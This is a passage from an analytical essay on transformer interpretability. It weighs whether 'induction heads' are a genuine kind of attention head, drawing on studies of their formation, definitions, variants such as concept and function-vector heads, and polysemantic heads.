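This is close to the kind of mechanism Boyd had in mind. Matching does little to reduce the loss if the head cannot copy, and copying helps much less if the head attends to the wrong place. Training therefore strengthens each part mainly when the others are present, so heads tend to end up with all of them. Matching and copying are still distinct properties. When Singh and colleagues increased the number of character types, matching took longer to learn but copying did not. When they increased the number of labels, copying took much longer to learn but matching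 did not.

Singh and colleagues also asked why a model forms several induction heads when one would do. All eight heads in the second layer showed some induction behaviour. Ablating the strongest lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and ablating any other made almost no difference. To test whether the weaker heads did anything, the researchers then ablated every second-layer head but one. The strongest head reached about 98 per cent accuracy alone, and the other seven together did about as well without it. Heads that attended more strongly to the correct label also tended to perform better alone. The extra heads did the same job but sped up learning, as models trained with only one second-layer head still learned the task, but more slowly.

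The redundancy fits the idea that induction heads are one kind, since they can largely replace one another. But their wiring is less tidy than in the 2021 description. Singh and colleagues found three previous-token heads in the first layer, each able to support at least one of the strongest induction heads, so the heads did not come in fixed pairs. A defender can call this a variation on one mechanism, because the induction head still gets information from the first layer about which token came before. The artificial task is a bigger limitation, because it rewards only the induction pattern, whereas a head in a language model may have other uses.

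### Predicting when and whether they form

If induction heads are a kind with definite causes, researchers should be able to predict when they will form. Aoyama and colleagues trained language models on 1 billion tokens of web text, changing how many sequences the model reads before each update of its weights (the batch size, B) and how many tokens each sequence contains (the context size, C). They defined the emergence point as the moment when the best head's prefix-matching score begins to rise sharply. The number of training tokens needed to reach it is approximately

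N = e^13.26 · B^0.63 · C^0.38

With sequences of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 46 million tokens for a batch of 16 and about 407 million for a batch of 512. Model size made no significant difference. Across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, the correlation between predicted and observed values was 0.986.

The formula can also be checked against the models in the 2022 paper, a comparison Aoyama and colleagues do not report. The small models read about a million tokens per update, in sequences of 8,192 tokens, so their batch size was about 128. The formula predicts that induction heads should form in them after about 0.4 billion tokens, well before the reported window of 1 to 3 billion. The sequences are longer than those Aoyama and colleagues trained on, and the slowly increasing learning rate may have delayed the heads' formation. Even so, the gap suggests that the formula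 needs adjusting for other training set-ups.

The batch and context sizes predict when induction heads form, but whether they form at all depends on the text. Aoyama and colleagues generated artificial text based on real word-pair statistics and controlled two properties of it. Frequency is how often a token that has already appeared with a successor appears again. Reliability is how often the same successor then follows. They trained 60 models on different combinations and found that reliability mattered more than twice as much as frequency. With a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, induction heads formed. With the two values swapped, they did not, even though 3 per cent of the tokens completed a repeated pair in both cases. The curve

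reliability = 0.156 · frequency^−0.378

marks where the predicted score of the best head is 0.5. At a frequency of 0.1, reliability has to be about 0.37 to reach this score. At a frequency of 0.01, it has to be about 0.89. This makes sense if the heads form because copying the previous successor reduces the loss, since copying an unreliable successor would often make the prediction worse.

The properties that characterise induction heads may occur together less consistently under unusual conditions. Aoyama and colleagues also trained models on text in which, apart from inserted repetitions, the current token has no influence on the next one. The prefix-matching measure detected no induction heads in these models, even when repetitions were frequent and reliable, but other measures detected some induction-like behaviour.

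These results support the case for a kind because they connect induction heads to causes in the training process and the data. They are weaker as predictions about the heads themselves. The prefix-matching score is part of the definition, so predicting it predicts only when a model will have induction heads, not what else is true of them. The timing formula may also not be specific to induction heads, since Aoyama and colleagues note that batch size has a similar effect on when models develop attention patterns that follow syntax. The findings about repetition are more closely tied to what an induction head does.

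### Other heads that form at the same time

Olsson and colleagues raised the main objection themselves. The phase change may be the point at which a model learns to combine heads from different layers. Induction heads depend on this ability, but so do many other possible mechanisms, and all of them might form at once. Large models have more heads available for these other mechanisms than small models do, so the others could together contribute more to in-context learning than induction heads. The shared timing would then be evidence for a broad category of heads that work in combination, and induction heads would be the ones researchers know how to test for.

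This is difficult to rule out in large models. Olsson and colleagues did not ablate heads in their full-scale models, where a complete set of ablations takes a lot of compute because there are more heads to remove and each run is larger. They rate the evidence that induction heads provide most in-context learning as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but medium and correlational for large ones.

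In small models, the smeared-key experiment shows that the improvement doesn't require a general ability to combine heads. A one-layer model cannot combine heads from different layers, yet it went through the phase change once its heads could match on the preceding token. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) gives further support from a toy model. It tracks 19 quantities that describe the model during training and finds that three of them, which together implement an induction head, grow larger than the rest. Training only those three produced the induction head in much the same way and slightly sooner, so it did not need help from any other mechanism. Neither result shows what else forms in a model with dozens of layers.

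For large models, Olsson and colleagues argue from continuity. Models of every size with more than one layer go through the phase change, form induction heads and end up with about the same in-context learning score. If a different mechanism took over at some size, they would expect some measurement to show it, and none does. But the score may be too crude to reveal such a change. Large models gain most of their advantage over small ones within the first ten tokens of a text, so their loss is already lower by the 50th token. Reducing it by another 0.4 nats is probably harder for them and may require mechanisms that small models lack.

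The objection weakens the claim about in-context learning more than the claim that induction heads are a kind. Induction heads could be a real kind even if other heads contributed half of a large model's in-context learning, just as influenza is a real disease even though other diseases also cause fever. But a defender still has to show that the high-scoring heads in large models belong to the same kind as those in small ones. Some of the heads in large models also translate or match abstract patterns, and Olsson and colleagues could only hypothesise that these heads use a more complex version of the same mechanism.

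## The case that it is a label fixed by a test

The evidence that high-scoring heads share a mechanism comes mostly from small models, yet researchers use the name "induction head" in models of every size. A sceptic can argue that the heads given this name in large models share only the fact that they passed a test. The category would then be like "students who scored above 80 in the exam". The scores are real and may be useful, but we wouldn't expect all the students to have reached their answers in the same way. This sceptic is a conventionalist about the category, but not about the individual heads.

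### Strict about behaviour, permissive about wiring

Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour because they could measure behaviour in large models but could not analyse the weights. They chose this definition for practical reasons, not because they had discovered that behaviour is what unites these heads.

They then found induction heads in every model they studied that had more than one layer. If the name stood for a mechanism, this would be a remarkable result, because models with 13 million and 13 billion parameters would have learned the same mechanism. It is less remarkable if the name stands for a behaviour. Text often repeats itself, so learning to continue repetitions helps a model predict it. Attention heads are the only parts of a transformer that move information between positions, so some of them have to retrieve what came next the first time. Finding induction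 heads in every model would then show that the models had all learned this behaviour, but not that they produce it in the same way.

The test is hard to pass by luck. On the sequences Olsson and colleagues used, a head that spread its attention evenly would score only about 0.03 for prefix matching, a small fraction of what the clearest induction heads score. The test is therefore strict about what a head does, but the sceptic objects that it accepts any wiring that directs attention to the right token. When Olsson and colleagues saw signs of different wiring in GPT-2, they described it as another way to implement induction heads, so those heads kept the name. The definition also sets no minimum score, so the number of heads that count as induction heads depends on the cutoff researchers choose.

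### A change of meaning in the middle of an argument

None of this would do any harm if everyone remembered which definition they were using. The Redwood researcher who distinguished mechanistic from behavioural induction heads argued in 2023 that people often forget. Many of those the researcher had talked to believed, wrongly, that someone had already worked out the mechanism of induction heads in larger language models. The researcher blamed a common way of introducing the subject, which goes roughly like this:

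1. A text introduces induction heads by the mechanistic definition, for which the evidence comes from small attention-only models.
2. The text adds that induction heads may be responsible for most in-context learning. The evidence for this comes from the 2022 paper, which used the behavioural definition.
3. The reader concludes that the two-head mechanism may be responsible for most in-context learning, including in large models.

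The conclusion does not follow, because "induction head" changes its meaning between the first step and the second. In the first step it means a head that has the two-head mechanism, and in the second it means a head that passes the behavioural test. Every head with the mechanism should also pass the test, but the conclusion requires that the heads that pass the test, or at least those that matter for in-context learning, also have the mechanism. Nobody had shown this for large models. The critic thought it overly optimistic to assume so, given that the two-head description is incomplete even for a two-layer model.

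The critic acknowledged that the Anthropic papers do not make this mistake themselves, but readers of the 2022 paper can easily make it. The introduction calls the induction head "a circuit", and the section on key concepts describes the pair of heads before it gives the behavioural definition. Olsson and colleagues also propose that large models contain circuits with "the same or similar mechanism" to the induction heads of two-layer models, and that these circuits do most of the in-context learning. This is the missing step from B to M, and they present it as a hypothesis. They grade each of their arguments by the strength and type of its evidence, and they label the extrapolation from small models to large ones "analogy" rather than "strong" or "medium". A short summary of the paper can easily omit that label.

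### Separate names for the circuit and the head

One remedy is to use two names. Neel Nanda, who worked on both Anthropic papers, defines an "induction circuit" in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* as a previous-token head and an induction head that together detect and continue repeated text. "Induction head" can then refer to any head with the right behaviour, which is how the critic from Redwood understood Nanda's usage. With two names, the faulty argument is easy to spot because it moves from a claim about induction circuits to one about induction heads. A head could also be an induction head without belonging to an induction circuit, as would be the case in GPT-2 if its induction heads find their targets without a previous-token head.

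The distinction is hard to maintain, even in the glossary. Another entry lists induction heads among the "end-to-end" circuits, meaning those that explain how a model gets all the way from input to output. A third describes attention heads "composing to form induction heads", so the induction head is again the whole arrangement rather than one part of it.

### A textbook and a survey from 2026

The confusion persists in *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a textbook for graduate students that follows almost exactly the pattern the critic described. It introduces induction heads as "a specialized circuit consisting of at least two attention heads" and explains how the second head uses K-composition to read what the first has written. It then reports, citing the 2022 paper, that "these heads" emerge in a phase transition that coincides with a sharp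 rise in in-context learning. It concludes that this was one of the first times anyone had traced a complex capability to a specific algorithm implemented across several layers.

This is a fair summary for small attention-only models, since Olsson and colleagues had both an account of the wiring and evidence from ablations. But the textbook does not restrict the claim to those models. The heads that emerged in the large models had high prefix-matching scores, but nobody had traced their algorithm. The book's formal description of the behaviour also mistakenly has the head attend to the earlier [A] and copy the next token, whereas an induction head attends to the token it copies. Taken literally, the description is of a head that would score zero for prefix matching, although a figure caption in the same section describes the behaviour correctly.

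Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) are more careful in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research. They define an induction head by where it attends and which logit it raises, and they use "induction circuit" for the pair. They say the pair is sufficient for the induction pattern in a two-layer model, and that the ablation evidence comes from "the attention-only model". Their account gives no grounds for inferring that the two-head circuit explains in-context learning in large models.

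Even so, the survey calls induction heads "a mechanism found in many modern language models", although its own definition doesn't require any particular mechanism. It also says that the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models but that "the core principle remains the same": context moves across layers, and the model uses it to retrieve tokens when a sequence repeats. This is probably true, but so it would be for almost any way of completing the induction pattern in a transformer with several layers. A model that matched tokens by content and one that tracked their positions would both fit the description, so it only restates the behaviour in terms that sound like a mechanism.

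A reader could still learn the subject from a 2026 textbook and come away with the belief that the critic had tried to correct three years earlier. Two texts are too few to show how common the confusion is.

### Why a good score does not identify a mechanism

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, make a broader complaint about interpretability research. They borrow the term "identification" from econometrics, where researchers have to state the assumptions under which their data support a causal claim. They argue that interpretability papers usually report a validation metric instead, such as how much a model's behaviour changes when researchers alter one of its parts. The metric shows that something happened, but not that the proposed mechanism is the reason.

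They illustrate this with a 2024 paper by Makelov and colleagues. Altering a model's internal activity along the direction that appeared to represent a feature changed the model's behaviour as expected, but activating a second direction at right angles to the first had the same effect. A researcher who tried only the first direction would have had an excellent result and no way of knowing that another direction could produce it too.

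Lin and Liu audited ten well-known papers to find out how common the problem is. None had a section setting out its identification assumptions. Five treated a validation metric as support for a causal claim without discussing those assumptions separately, and three more did so in part. The other two, both critiques of existing methods, kept the metric separate from the assumptions. In a second audit, two people independently judged each of 30 papers. Between 19 and 26 of the papers substituted a metric for an assumption, depending on how Lin and Liu settled disagreements between the judges.

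These numbers are rough. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers themselves, and only one person coded them. In the larger audit, the coders saw only titles and abstracts, which rarely show whether a paper has a section on assumptions, so the finding that none of the 30 had one means little. The two coders agreed only moderately on whether a paper had substituted a metric, and less on whether it had disclosed its assumptions. The ten papers include neither of the Anthropic papers on induction heads. Lin and Liu say they want to illustrate a gap, not estimate its size.

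Their reasoning still applies to induction heads. A prefix-matching score of 0.9 is a sound measurement of where a head attends. To infer from it that the head reads its keys from a previous-token head, a researcher has to assume that no other wiring in that model could produce the same score. Ablation does not remove this assumption. If in-context learning gets worse without the head, then the head was contributing, but it could have been finding its target by some other mechanism. Olsson and colleagues do much of what Lin and Liu ask for, because they say whether each line of evidence is causal, correlational or mechanistic and discuss other explanations. The sceptic objects mainly to how the term is used afterwards, when other researchers compute the score and take the mechanism for granted.

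### When a test is only provisional

The obvious reply is that sciences often start with a test and discover the cause later. Doctors used to diagnose diabetes by sugar in the urine, long before they knew that the disease involves too much glucose in the blood. People with a rarer condition, renal glycosuria, also have sugar in their urine, but their blood glucose is normal and their kidneys fail to reabsorb it. They would have tested positive for diabetes under the old test, but doctors now say they don't have the disease. The old test was useful but sometimes gave the wrong answer, which was possible only because "diabetes" never meant just having sugar in the urine.

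Olsson and colleagues checked their test against the mechanism in small models, using eigenvalue results and heads they had fully reverse engineered. The 2021 paper had reverse engineered only one induction head fully, but they say they had since done the same for others. The critic from Redwood accepts the scores as a starting point for investigating a head, and thinks Olsson and colleagues intended them that way.

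A test is provisional, rather than the definition of a label, if a head can pass it without being an induction head or fail it and still be one. The 2022 paper has evidence for both readings. Olsson and colleagues treated the low scores that some heads got without a start token as mistakes, which they could do only because they had some idea of an induction head apart from the score. But where behaviour and wiring suggested different answers, behaviour decided whether a head counted. The heads in GPT-2 were still called induction heads despite signs of a different mechanism, and Olsson and colleagues describe their models with blended keys as able to form induction heads at any depth, even with a single layer and so no earlier head to rely on. Doctors did the opposite with renal glycosuria, which they classified by its cause rather than by the test result.

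A defender can say that this is as it should be, because "induction head" names a functional kind, like pain, and no discovery about a head's wiring should change whether it counts as one. That position is consistent, but it means a high score would no longer be a reason to believe anything about how a head works. The category would then be useful only if it predicted what its members do outside the test. It does in small attention-only models, as the ablations on real text showed. The sceptic's case is therefore weak for those models and much stronger for the large ones in the 2022 paper, which contains no such evidence about them.

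Researchers who want the test to be provisional in large models too could say in advance what would make them withdraw the name. For example, they might decide that a head scoring 0.9 is not an induction head if its keys contain nothing about the preceding token. If they would keep calling it an induction head whatever they found inside, the sceptic is right that the name refers to a test result.

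## The case that one name covers several kinds

Researchers have changed the test for what counts as an "induction head", so even as a label, the name no longer stands for a single definition. Since 2022 they have described semantic, statistical, symbolic and concept-level induction heads, usually by keeping part of the original definition and replacing the rest. These heads may therefore belong to several real kinds whose differences the shared name hides. To judge this, we need to know what each extension kept and whether experiments can separate the new heads from the original ones.

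### Three heads in a large model

Olsson and colleagues began stretching the term "induction head" in their 2022 paper. They picked out three heads in their 13-billion-parameter model that pass the random-token test, and each also has its own behavior on other text.

| Head | Copying score | Prefix-matching score |
|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Translation | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Pattern matching | 0.69 | 0.94 |

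The literal-copying head behaves as the definition suggests, predicting names, phrases and whole sentences when they recur in ordinary text. The translation head works on text repeated in English, French and German. It attends to the word in an earlier version whose translation should come next, skipping back and forth where the word order differs.

To study the pattern-matching head, Olsson and colleagues wrote lines of two words and a number, where the number depends on the categories of the words, such as a month followed by an animal. When the model is about to predict the number for "January bird", the head attends mainly to the line with "April fish" and not to "grey bird", which shares a word but has the wrong pattern. About 65 per cent of its attention goes to the right places. With four patterns, choosing earlier lines at random would give about 25 per cent.

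A copying score of 0.20 looks too low for a head that is supposed to copy, but the scale is misleading. Let a be the amount by which the head raises the logit of the attended token, and T the total for all 25 tokens in the sample. The description that Olsson and colleagues give of the score fits

r = a / (a + T), score = 4r − 1

since they say that r runs from 0 to 0.5 before rescaling. A head that raised all 25 tokens equally would score about −0.85. A score of 0.20 means that the attended token gets about 43 per cent of the total increase, more than ten times an equal share. The translation head therefore meets the definition, which requires only that a head raise the logit of the token it attends to.

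The score is probably so much lower than the other two because a head that attends to "chien" and promotes "dog" isn't copying the token it attends to. Olsson and colleagues noticed that even when this head attends to the right word, it does not always directly raise the logit of the translation. They guess that later layers complete the translation. If so, the head writes something closer to a meaning than to a token. It fits the matching part of the definition but only a weaker form of the copying part.

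Olsson and colleagues suggest a reason for grouping the three heads together. All of them seem to follow the rule [A\*][B\*] … [A] → [B], where A\* resembles A and B\* resembles B. When the earlier text is identical to the current text, the best match for a token is the token itself, so the rule reduces to the induction pattern, just as translating English into English is copying. On this view, literal copying is a special case of abstract matching. Olsson and colleagues qualify this with a "perhaps", and also consider that a head might copy literally when it reads tokens directly and match abstractly when it reads features that earlier layers have computed.

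The examples show that one head can both copy and translate. They can't show that heads that translate usually copy as well, because Olsson and colleagues only presented heads that pass the random-token test, which excludes any head that translates well but can't copy random tokens.

### Looser and stricter uses

Later studies of large models both loosened and tightened the requirements. In *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022) measured prefix-matching and copying scores in OPT-66B, a 66-billion-parameter model. They found that the heads that mattered most for tasks shown by example tended to have higher prefix-matching scores, and concluded that induction heads can do much more than match and copy.

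In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) identified induction heads by prefix matching alone, without testing for copying. They argued that a high prefix-matching score is specific to induction heads, whereas less relevant heads often copy. About 30 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B had a prefix-matching score of at least 0.3.

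By contrast, *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) counts a head as an induction head only if both of its scores are above the 95th percentile for the model. Seven of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct qualify. The study uses this rule to show that its ten "opinion heads", which respond when a prompt suggests a particular answer, are not induction heads. Such a strict rule would serve no purpose if any head that retrieves something from the prompt counted as an induction head.

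### Semantic induction heads

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning*, moved much further from the definition by looking for heads that connect related words. In a text about a nice pen for writing, a semantic induction head attends to "pen" and raises the logit of "nice", which describes the pen, or "writing", which is what the pen is for.

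They searched InternLM2-1.8B, a model with 384 heads, using 1,000 paragraphs with annotated relations. For each pair of related words, they considered a head only if it gave one word more than 2.2 times as much attention as any other token. They then processed the head's output much as for the copying score, but with probabilities in place of logits. If q is the result for each earlier token, the head's score for that pair is

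relation index = q(related word) / Σ q(earlier tokens)

The head gets credit here for raising the related word instead of the word it attends to.

For subject-verb and verb-object pairs, the best heads had an index of about 0.3. The index stayed below 0.1 when Ren and colleagues replaced the related word with an arbitrary one. They also tested seven relations between entities, such as "part of" and "used for", and found 5 to 15 heads for each.

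Neither half of the 2022 definition holds here. The current token doesn't have to match anything earlier in the text, and the head promotes a different token from the one it attends to. The only remaining similarity is that the head retrieves a word from earlier in the text, since the index counts only positions after both words have appeared. But the copying heads in one-layer models do this too, and the random-token test was meant to exclude them.

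Ren and colleagues also trained a model from scratch to see when these heads form. The relation index of some heads began to rise after 1,000 to 2,000 training steps, about when the model started to infer the rule behind a set of examples. Copying scores began to rise in some heads after about 200 steps and to fall in others after about 1,000. Ren and colleagues suggest that copying can interfere once a task requires a rule. This evidence about timing would better support two kinds of head if the heads whose copying scores fell were the ones whose relation indexes rose, or if removing each group damaged different tasks. The relations also don't divide the heads into separate groups, because different relations often share heads.

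### Copying tokens and copying words

In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) argue that models have two kinds of induction head, which copy units of different sizes. A tokenizer might split "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing". The familiar kind of induction head, which they call a token induction head, copies these pieces one at a time, while a concept induction head copies the whole word at once.

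The name "dual-route" comes from psychology. Readers can sound a word out from its letters or recognise it as a whole, and some people lose the first ability after a brain injury. One such patient read "canary" as "parrot", so he had understood the word without being able to use its spelling.

To find concept induction heads, Feucht and colleagues used a procedure called patching, which moves a head's output from one run of the model to another:

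1. They give the model a string of random tokens followed by "waxwing", then the same string again followed by "w".
2. They give it a second prompt in which different random tokens replace the first half, so there is nothing to copy.
3. They take one head's output from the first run, at the position just before the final "w", and insert it at the same position in the second run.
4. They measure how much more probable "ax" becomes one position later.

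The prompt already contains the "w", so a head that carries only the next token is no help in predicting "ax". A head that carries the whole word is. With c₂ as the second token of a word, the score for a head h is

concept score(h) = average of [P(c₂ with h patched) − P(c₂ without patching)]

over 1,024 names and phrases. The token score is the same, except that it uses random tokens and measures the probability of the very next one.

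Feucht and colleagues found no correlation between heads' token scores and concept scores in Llama-3-8b, and a negative one in Llama-2-7b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b. If heads shared one general ability to copy, the correlation should be positive. Token heads and concept heads also attend to different places. When Llama-2-7b is about to repeat "windowpane", split into "window", "p" and "ane", its token heads attend to "window" and its concept heads to "ane". Models tend to gather information about a whole word at its last token, so it makes sense for concept heads to attend there. A concept head can therefore copy a word while failing the prefix-matching test, which counts only attention to the next token.

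Single heads have tiny effects. The best concept head in Llama-2-7b raises the probability of the second token by 0.0011, about ten times the effect of the next best. Ablating many heads together gives stronger evidence. Feucht and colleagues gave the model a list of ten words followed by a second list to complete, made up of translations, synonyms, antonyms or exact copies of those words. They also used lists of nonsense tokens.

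In Llama-2-7b, ablating the top token heads destroyed the copying of nonsense but left translation, synonyms and antonyms intact. Ablating the top concept heads did the opposite. The model could still copy ordinary English words in both cases, presumably because either set of heads is enough. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation and value it because a difference in difficulty cannot easily explain it. If nonsense were harder to copy than French is to translate, ablating either set of heads should affect nonsense first.

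Feucht and colleagues ablated 32 token heads in Llama-2-7b and prompted it to copy a sentence exactly. It paraphrased instead, changing "in many cases" to "many times" and rearranging the end of the sentence. Llama-3-8b, also with token heads ablated, was asked to repeat a short Python loop and wrote a one-line list comprehension that does the same thing.

This counts against the idea that literal copying is only abstract matching applied to identical text. If it were, removing the heads that handle translation should also damage the copying of nonsense. A defender could reply that other heads take over the copying, but if those heads copy tokens and do not translate, the heads already fall into two groups.

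The separation is less clean in other models. Ablating concept heads in OLMo-2-7b also somewhat impaired nonsense copying, and ablating token heads in Pythia-6.9b also impaired translation, synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues have no good explanation for the Pythia result. They point out that Pythia was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the others, so the two routes may not have fully separated yet. If that is right, token and concept heads are distinct only in models with enough training.

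### Counting instead of copying

The name "statistical induction head" comes from work on Markov chains, and it changes the definition much less. A Markov chain is a random sequence in which the probabilities for the next token depend only on the current one. If "a" has appeared four times, followed by "b" three times and "c" once, the natural prediction after another "a" is "b" with a probability of about 3/4. An induction head can produce this prediction by spreading its attention evenly over everything that has followed "a" and copying all of it:

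weight on b = (times b followed a) / (times a appeared earlier)

Such a head still matches the current token and copies what came next, and differs only in combining several earlier cases instead of relying on one. The random-token test would not detect this difference, because each token in the test always has the same successor. A head that scores 0.9 could be averaging over every match or using only the latest one. The two would make different predictions whenever a word has had more than one successor, but this looks like variation within a kind, much as some induction heads match several preceding tokens and others only one.

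### Function-vector heads

In a prompt such as "hot → cold, tall → short, early →", the model has to infer that the task is to give the opposite, and no earlier token contains the answer. Some heads carry information about which task the prompt demonstrates. Their combined output is called a function vector, and adding it to the model's computation on an unrelated prompt can make the model give opposites for that prompt too.

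Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared these function-vector (FV) heads with induction heads in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. To score a head, they shuffled the answers in a prompt so that the examples no longer showed a consistent task. They then replaced the head's output with its average output on intact prompts and measured how much this helped:

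FV score = P(correct answer with replacement) − P(correct answer without)

The definition of an FV head therefore requires neither prefix matching nor copying. Yin and Steinhardt treat FV heads as distinct from induction heads and as the main alternative to them. But according to Feucht and colleagues, Yang and colleagues call the same heads "symbolic induction heads" because they perform induction over abstract variables.

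Yin and Steinhardt compared the top 2 per cent of heads by induction score with the top 2 per cent by FV score, and found no overlap in seven models and 5 to 15 per cent in the other five. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the top 2 per cent contains so few heads. It is a single head in the smallest model, which has 48, and about 20 in a model with 1,024, where two unrelated rankings would share less than half a head on average. The top heads can therefore differ without the rankings being opposed, and the scores are in fact correlated. In most models, the top FV heads are at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the top induction heads are about as high for FV.

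This correlation can confound ablation studies, because a researcher who removes the heads with the highest induction scores also removes some FV heads. Yin and Steinhardt therefore ablated induction heads while leaving the top 2 per cent of FV heads intact, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads this way harmed performance on tasks shown by example about as little as removing random heads did. Removing FV heads still harmed it seriously.

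They got a different result with the measure that Olsson and colleagues used, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this difference more than removing FV heads did, although the gap narrowed as models grew. So Olsson and colleagues may have been right about one meaning of in-context learning, even if FV heads matter more for the other. The behaviour that Bansal and colleagues attributed to induction heads in OPT-66B may also have come partly from heads with high induction and FV scores.

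FV heads also differ from concept heads, although in both Llama models the head with the highest concept score also has the highest FV score. Feucht and colleagues took head outputs from a prompt that translated a word from Spanish to Italian and inserted them into a prompt that translated a different word from Japanese to Chinese. When they moved the outputs of concept heads, the model gave the Spanish word's meaning in Chinese. In a similar experiment with FV heads, the meaning stayed the same but the output language changed. Concept heads therefore appear to carry the meaning of a word, while FV heads carry the task to perform on it.

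### Heads that change type

Yin and Steinhardt report that many induction heads turn into FV heads during training, but never the reverse. Their data supports this for the seven Pythia models they followed over eight checkpoints. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and FV heads at around step 16,000. Many of the heads that ended up with the highest FV scores had early induction scores as high as those of dedicated induction heads, but these fell as their FV scores rose. The heads with the highest final induction scores had low FV scores throughout training.

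The evidence comes from only one family of models, and the induction score measures only attention, so we can't tell from it whether the early heads also copied. Feucht and colleagues saw something similar in OLMo-2-7b, where some of the top concept heads had high token scores earlier in training, but the pattern was less clear in Pythia-6.9b.

Yin and Steinhardt consider two interpretations. Induction may be a stepping stone that a head abandons once it has learned something more useful. Alternatively, the head may still do both jobs at the end of training, and its induction score may fall only because its attention now serves several purposes. They object to the second interpretation that removing FV heads without significant induction scores still harms the model a lot. But they count an FV head as "pure" if it is outside the top 2 per cent for induction, which includes heads at the 95th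 percentile, where many FV heads are. This weakens their objection. A better test would be to ablate the converted heads late in training and see whether the model gets worse at copying random tokens.

The types could still be real even if heads do change from one to another. A uranium atom can decay into thorium, and chemists still treat the two as different elements. But a head would belong to a kind only at a particular time, so a researcher who finds an induction head at step 1,000 couldn't assume that it will still be one at the end of training. If all induction heads became FV heads, we might think of the two as one kind at different ages. Since many remain induction heads, the change is more like a stem cell becoming a muscle cell, and biologists classify those separately because they do different things.

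If the second interpretation is right, the heads whose scores fall have kept their old function and gained a new one, so they have not changed type. Their scores fall because of a weakness in the test.

### A genus or a family resemblance

One way to keep the name for all these heads is to treat "induction head" as a genus with several species, which requires a feature that every member shares and other heads lack. The alternative is to say that the heads share only what Ludwig Wittgenstein called a family resemblance. He pointed out that board games, ball games and card games have no single feature in common, only overlapping similarities.

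| Type of head | What it matches | Where it attends | What it promotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | The current token | The token that came next | That token |
| Statistical | The current token | Every token that came next | Those tokens, in proportion |
| Pattern matching | A line of the same pattern | The label of that line | That label |
| Translation | Text with the same meaning | The word that came next | Its translation |
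| Concept | An earlier copy of the text | The end of the word that came next | The whole word |
| Semantic | Nothing | A word in a relation | The word related to it |
| Function-vector | Not specified | Not specified | Answers that fit the task |

Each head in the first five rows finds an earlier place that resembles the current one and promotes what came next there, although "resembles" and "what came next" are more abstract for some heads than for others. This shared behavior is a reasonable candidate for a genus. It excludes ordinary copying heads, which do not need a match, as well as semantic induction heads and FV heads. A genus broad enough to include those would have to cover any head that uses earlier text to influence the prediction, and a large share of the heads in a transformer do that.

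The family-resemblance view can include every type in the table, since each shares something with at least one other. It probably describes accurately how researchers have used the name. But it gives us no reason to expect that a discovery about one type will hold for another, and kinds are useful mostly because they justify that expectation.

The dissociations best support treating FV heads as a separate kind, because removing them damages different abilities and moving their outputs changes the task instead of the content. Token and concept heads also dissociate, most clearly in Llama-2-7b, but both copy what came next and either can copy ordinary English. This is roughly what we would expect of two species in one genus. There is no comparable evidence that statistical heads or the pattern-matching head of 2022 form separate groups.

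Even if induction heads form a real, broad kind, much of what researchers know about them concerns one type within it. The work on wiring in small models, including the ablations, is about heads that match and copy tokens. A concept head might find its target in the same way, but its target is the end of a word, and someone would have to trace how the head finds it.

Some heads also do not fit into a single kind. In Llama-2-7b, the head with the third-highest token score also attends to the ends of words, and Feucht and colleagues suggest that such heads may copy the next "thing", whether that is a token or a concept. Every model they studied has a few heads that seem to do both. Classifying the operations that heads perform, rather than the heads themselves, avoids having to put one head in two kinds at once.

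## The case that the attention head is the wrong unit

The first three positions disagree about whether attention heads can be sorted into kinds. A fourth accepts that induction is a real computation but denies that it has to belong to particular heads. Fermentation is a real process carried out by yeast, some bacteria and hard-working muscle cells, but we don't treat those cells as a natural kind. Similarly, a transformer might complete the induction pattern with part of one head and part of another, while both heads also do unrelated work.

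The attention head may be the wrong unit because engineers decide how many heads a model has before training, and training then finds whatever weights reduce the loss. GPT-2 small has 144 heads because its designers gave it 12 layers of 12, and it would be a coincidence if it had exactly 144 distinct functions to perform. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by researchers from many organisations, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) argue that networks do not naturally divide into their architectural parts. Early researchers studied single neurons and found that many respond to several unrelated things. Sharkey and colleagues think that attention heads are no better as units, and that whole layers are too coarse. Apollo Research (2025), an AI safety organisation, gives the example that a model's mechanism for storing the fact that the sky is blue could extend across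 many neurons in several layers.

### One head with several jobs

A head that carries out several unrelated behaviours is polysemantic. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, describe an unusually clear example from Claude Haiku 3.5, one of Anthropic's language models. HeadVis is a tool for seeing what a head does across a wide range of text, and they used it to re-examine a head that Anthropic had already studied for its part in tracking the width of a line. For that purpose, the head attends from one newline to an earlier one. It turned out to have two other behaviours:

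- **Years.** The tokenizer splits 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1".
- **Long words.** The tokenizer splits "interpretability" into "interpret" and "ability", and the head attends from "ability" to "interpret".

A person might see these as three behaviours even if the head computes them as one. To check, Luger and colleagues plotted the head's queries, keys and outputs along the directions in which they varied most. The behaviours formed separate clusters in all three plots. The researchers regard such plots as a source of hypotheses, not a test, but the clusters and the attention patterns together made them fairly confident that the head is polysemantic. A more direct test would be to build three heads that each have one of the behaviours and together reproduce the original head.

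Even the head's behaviour on years was hard to describe exactly. When Luger and colleagues varied the year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. Nothing in their earlier analysis had suggested that limit.

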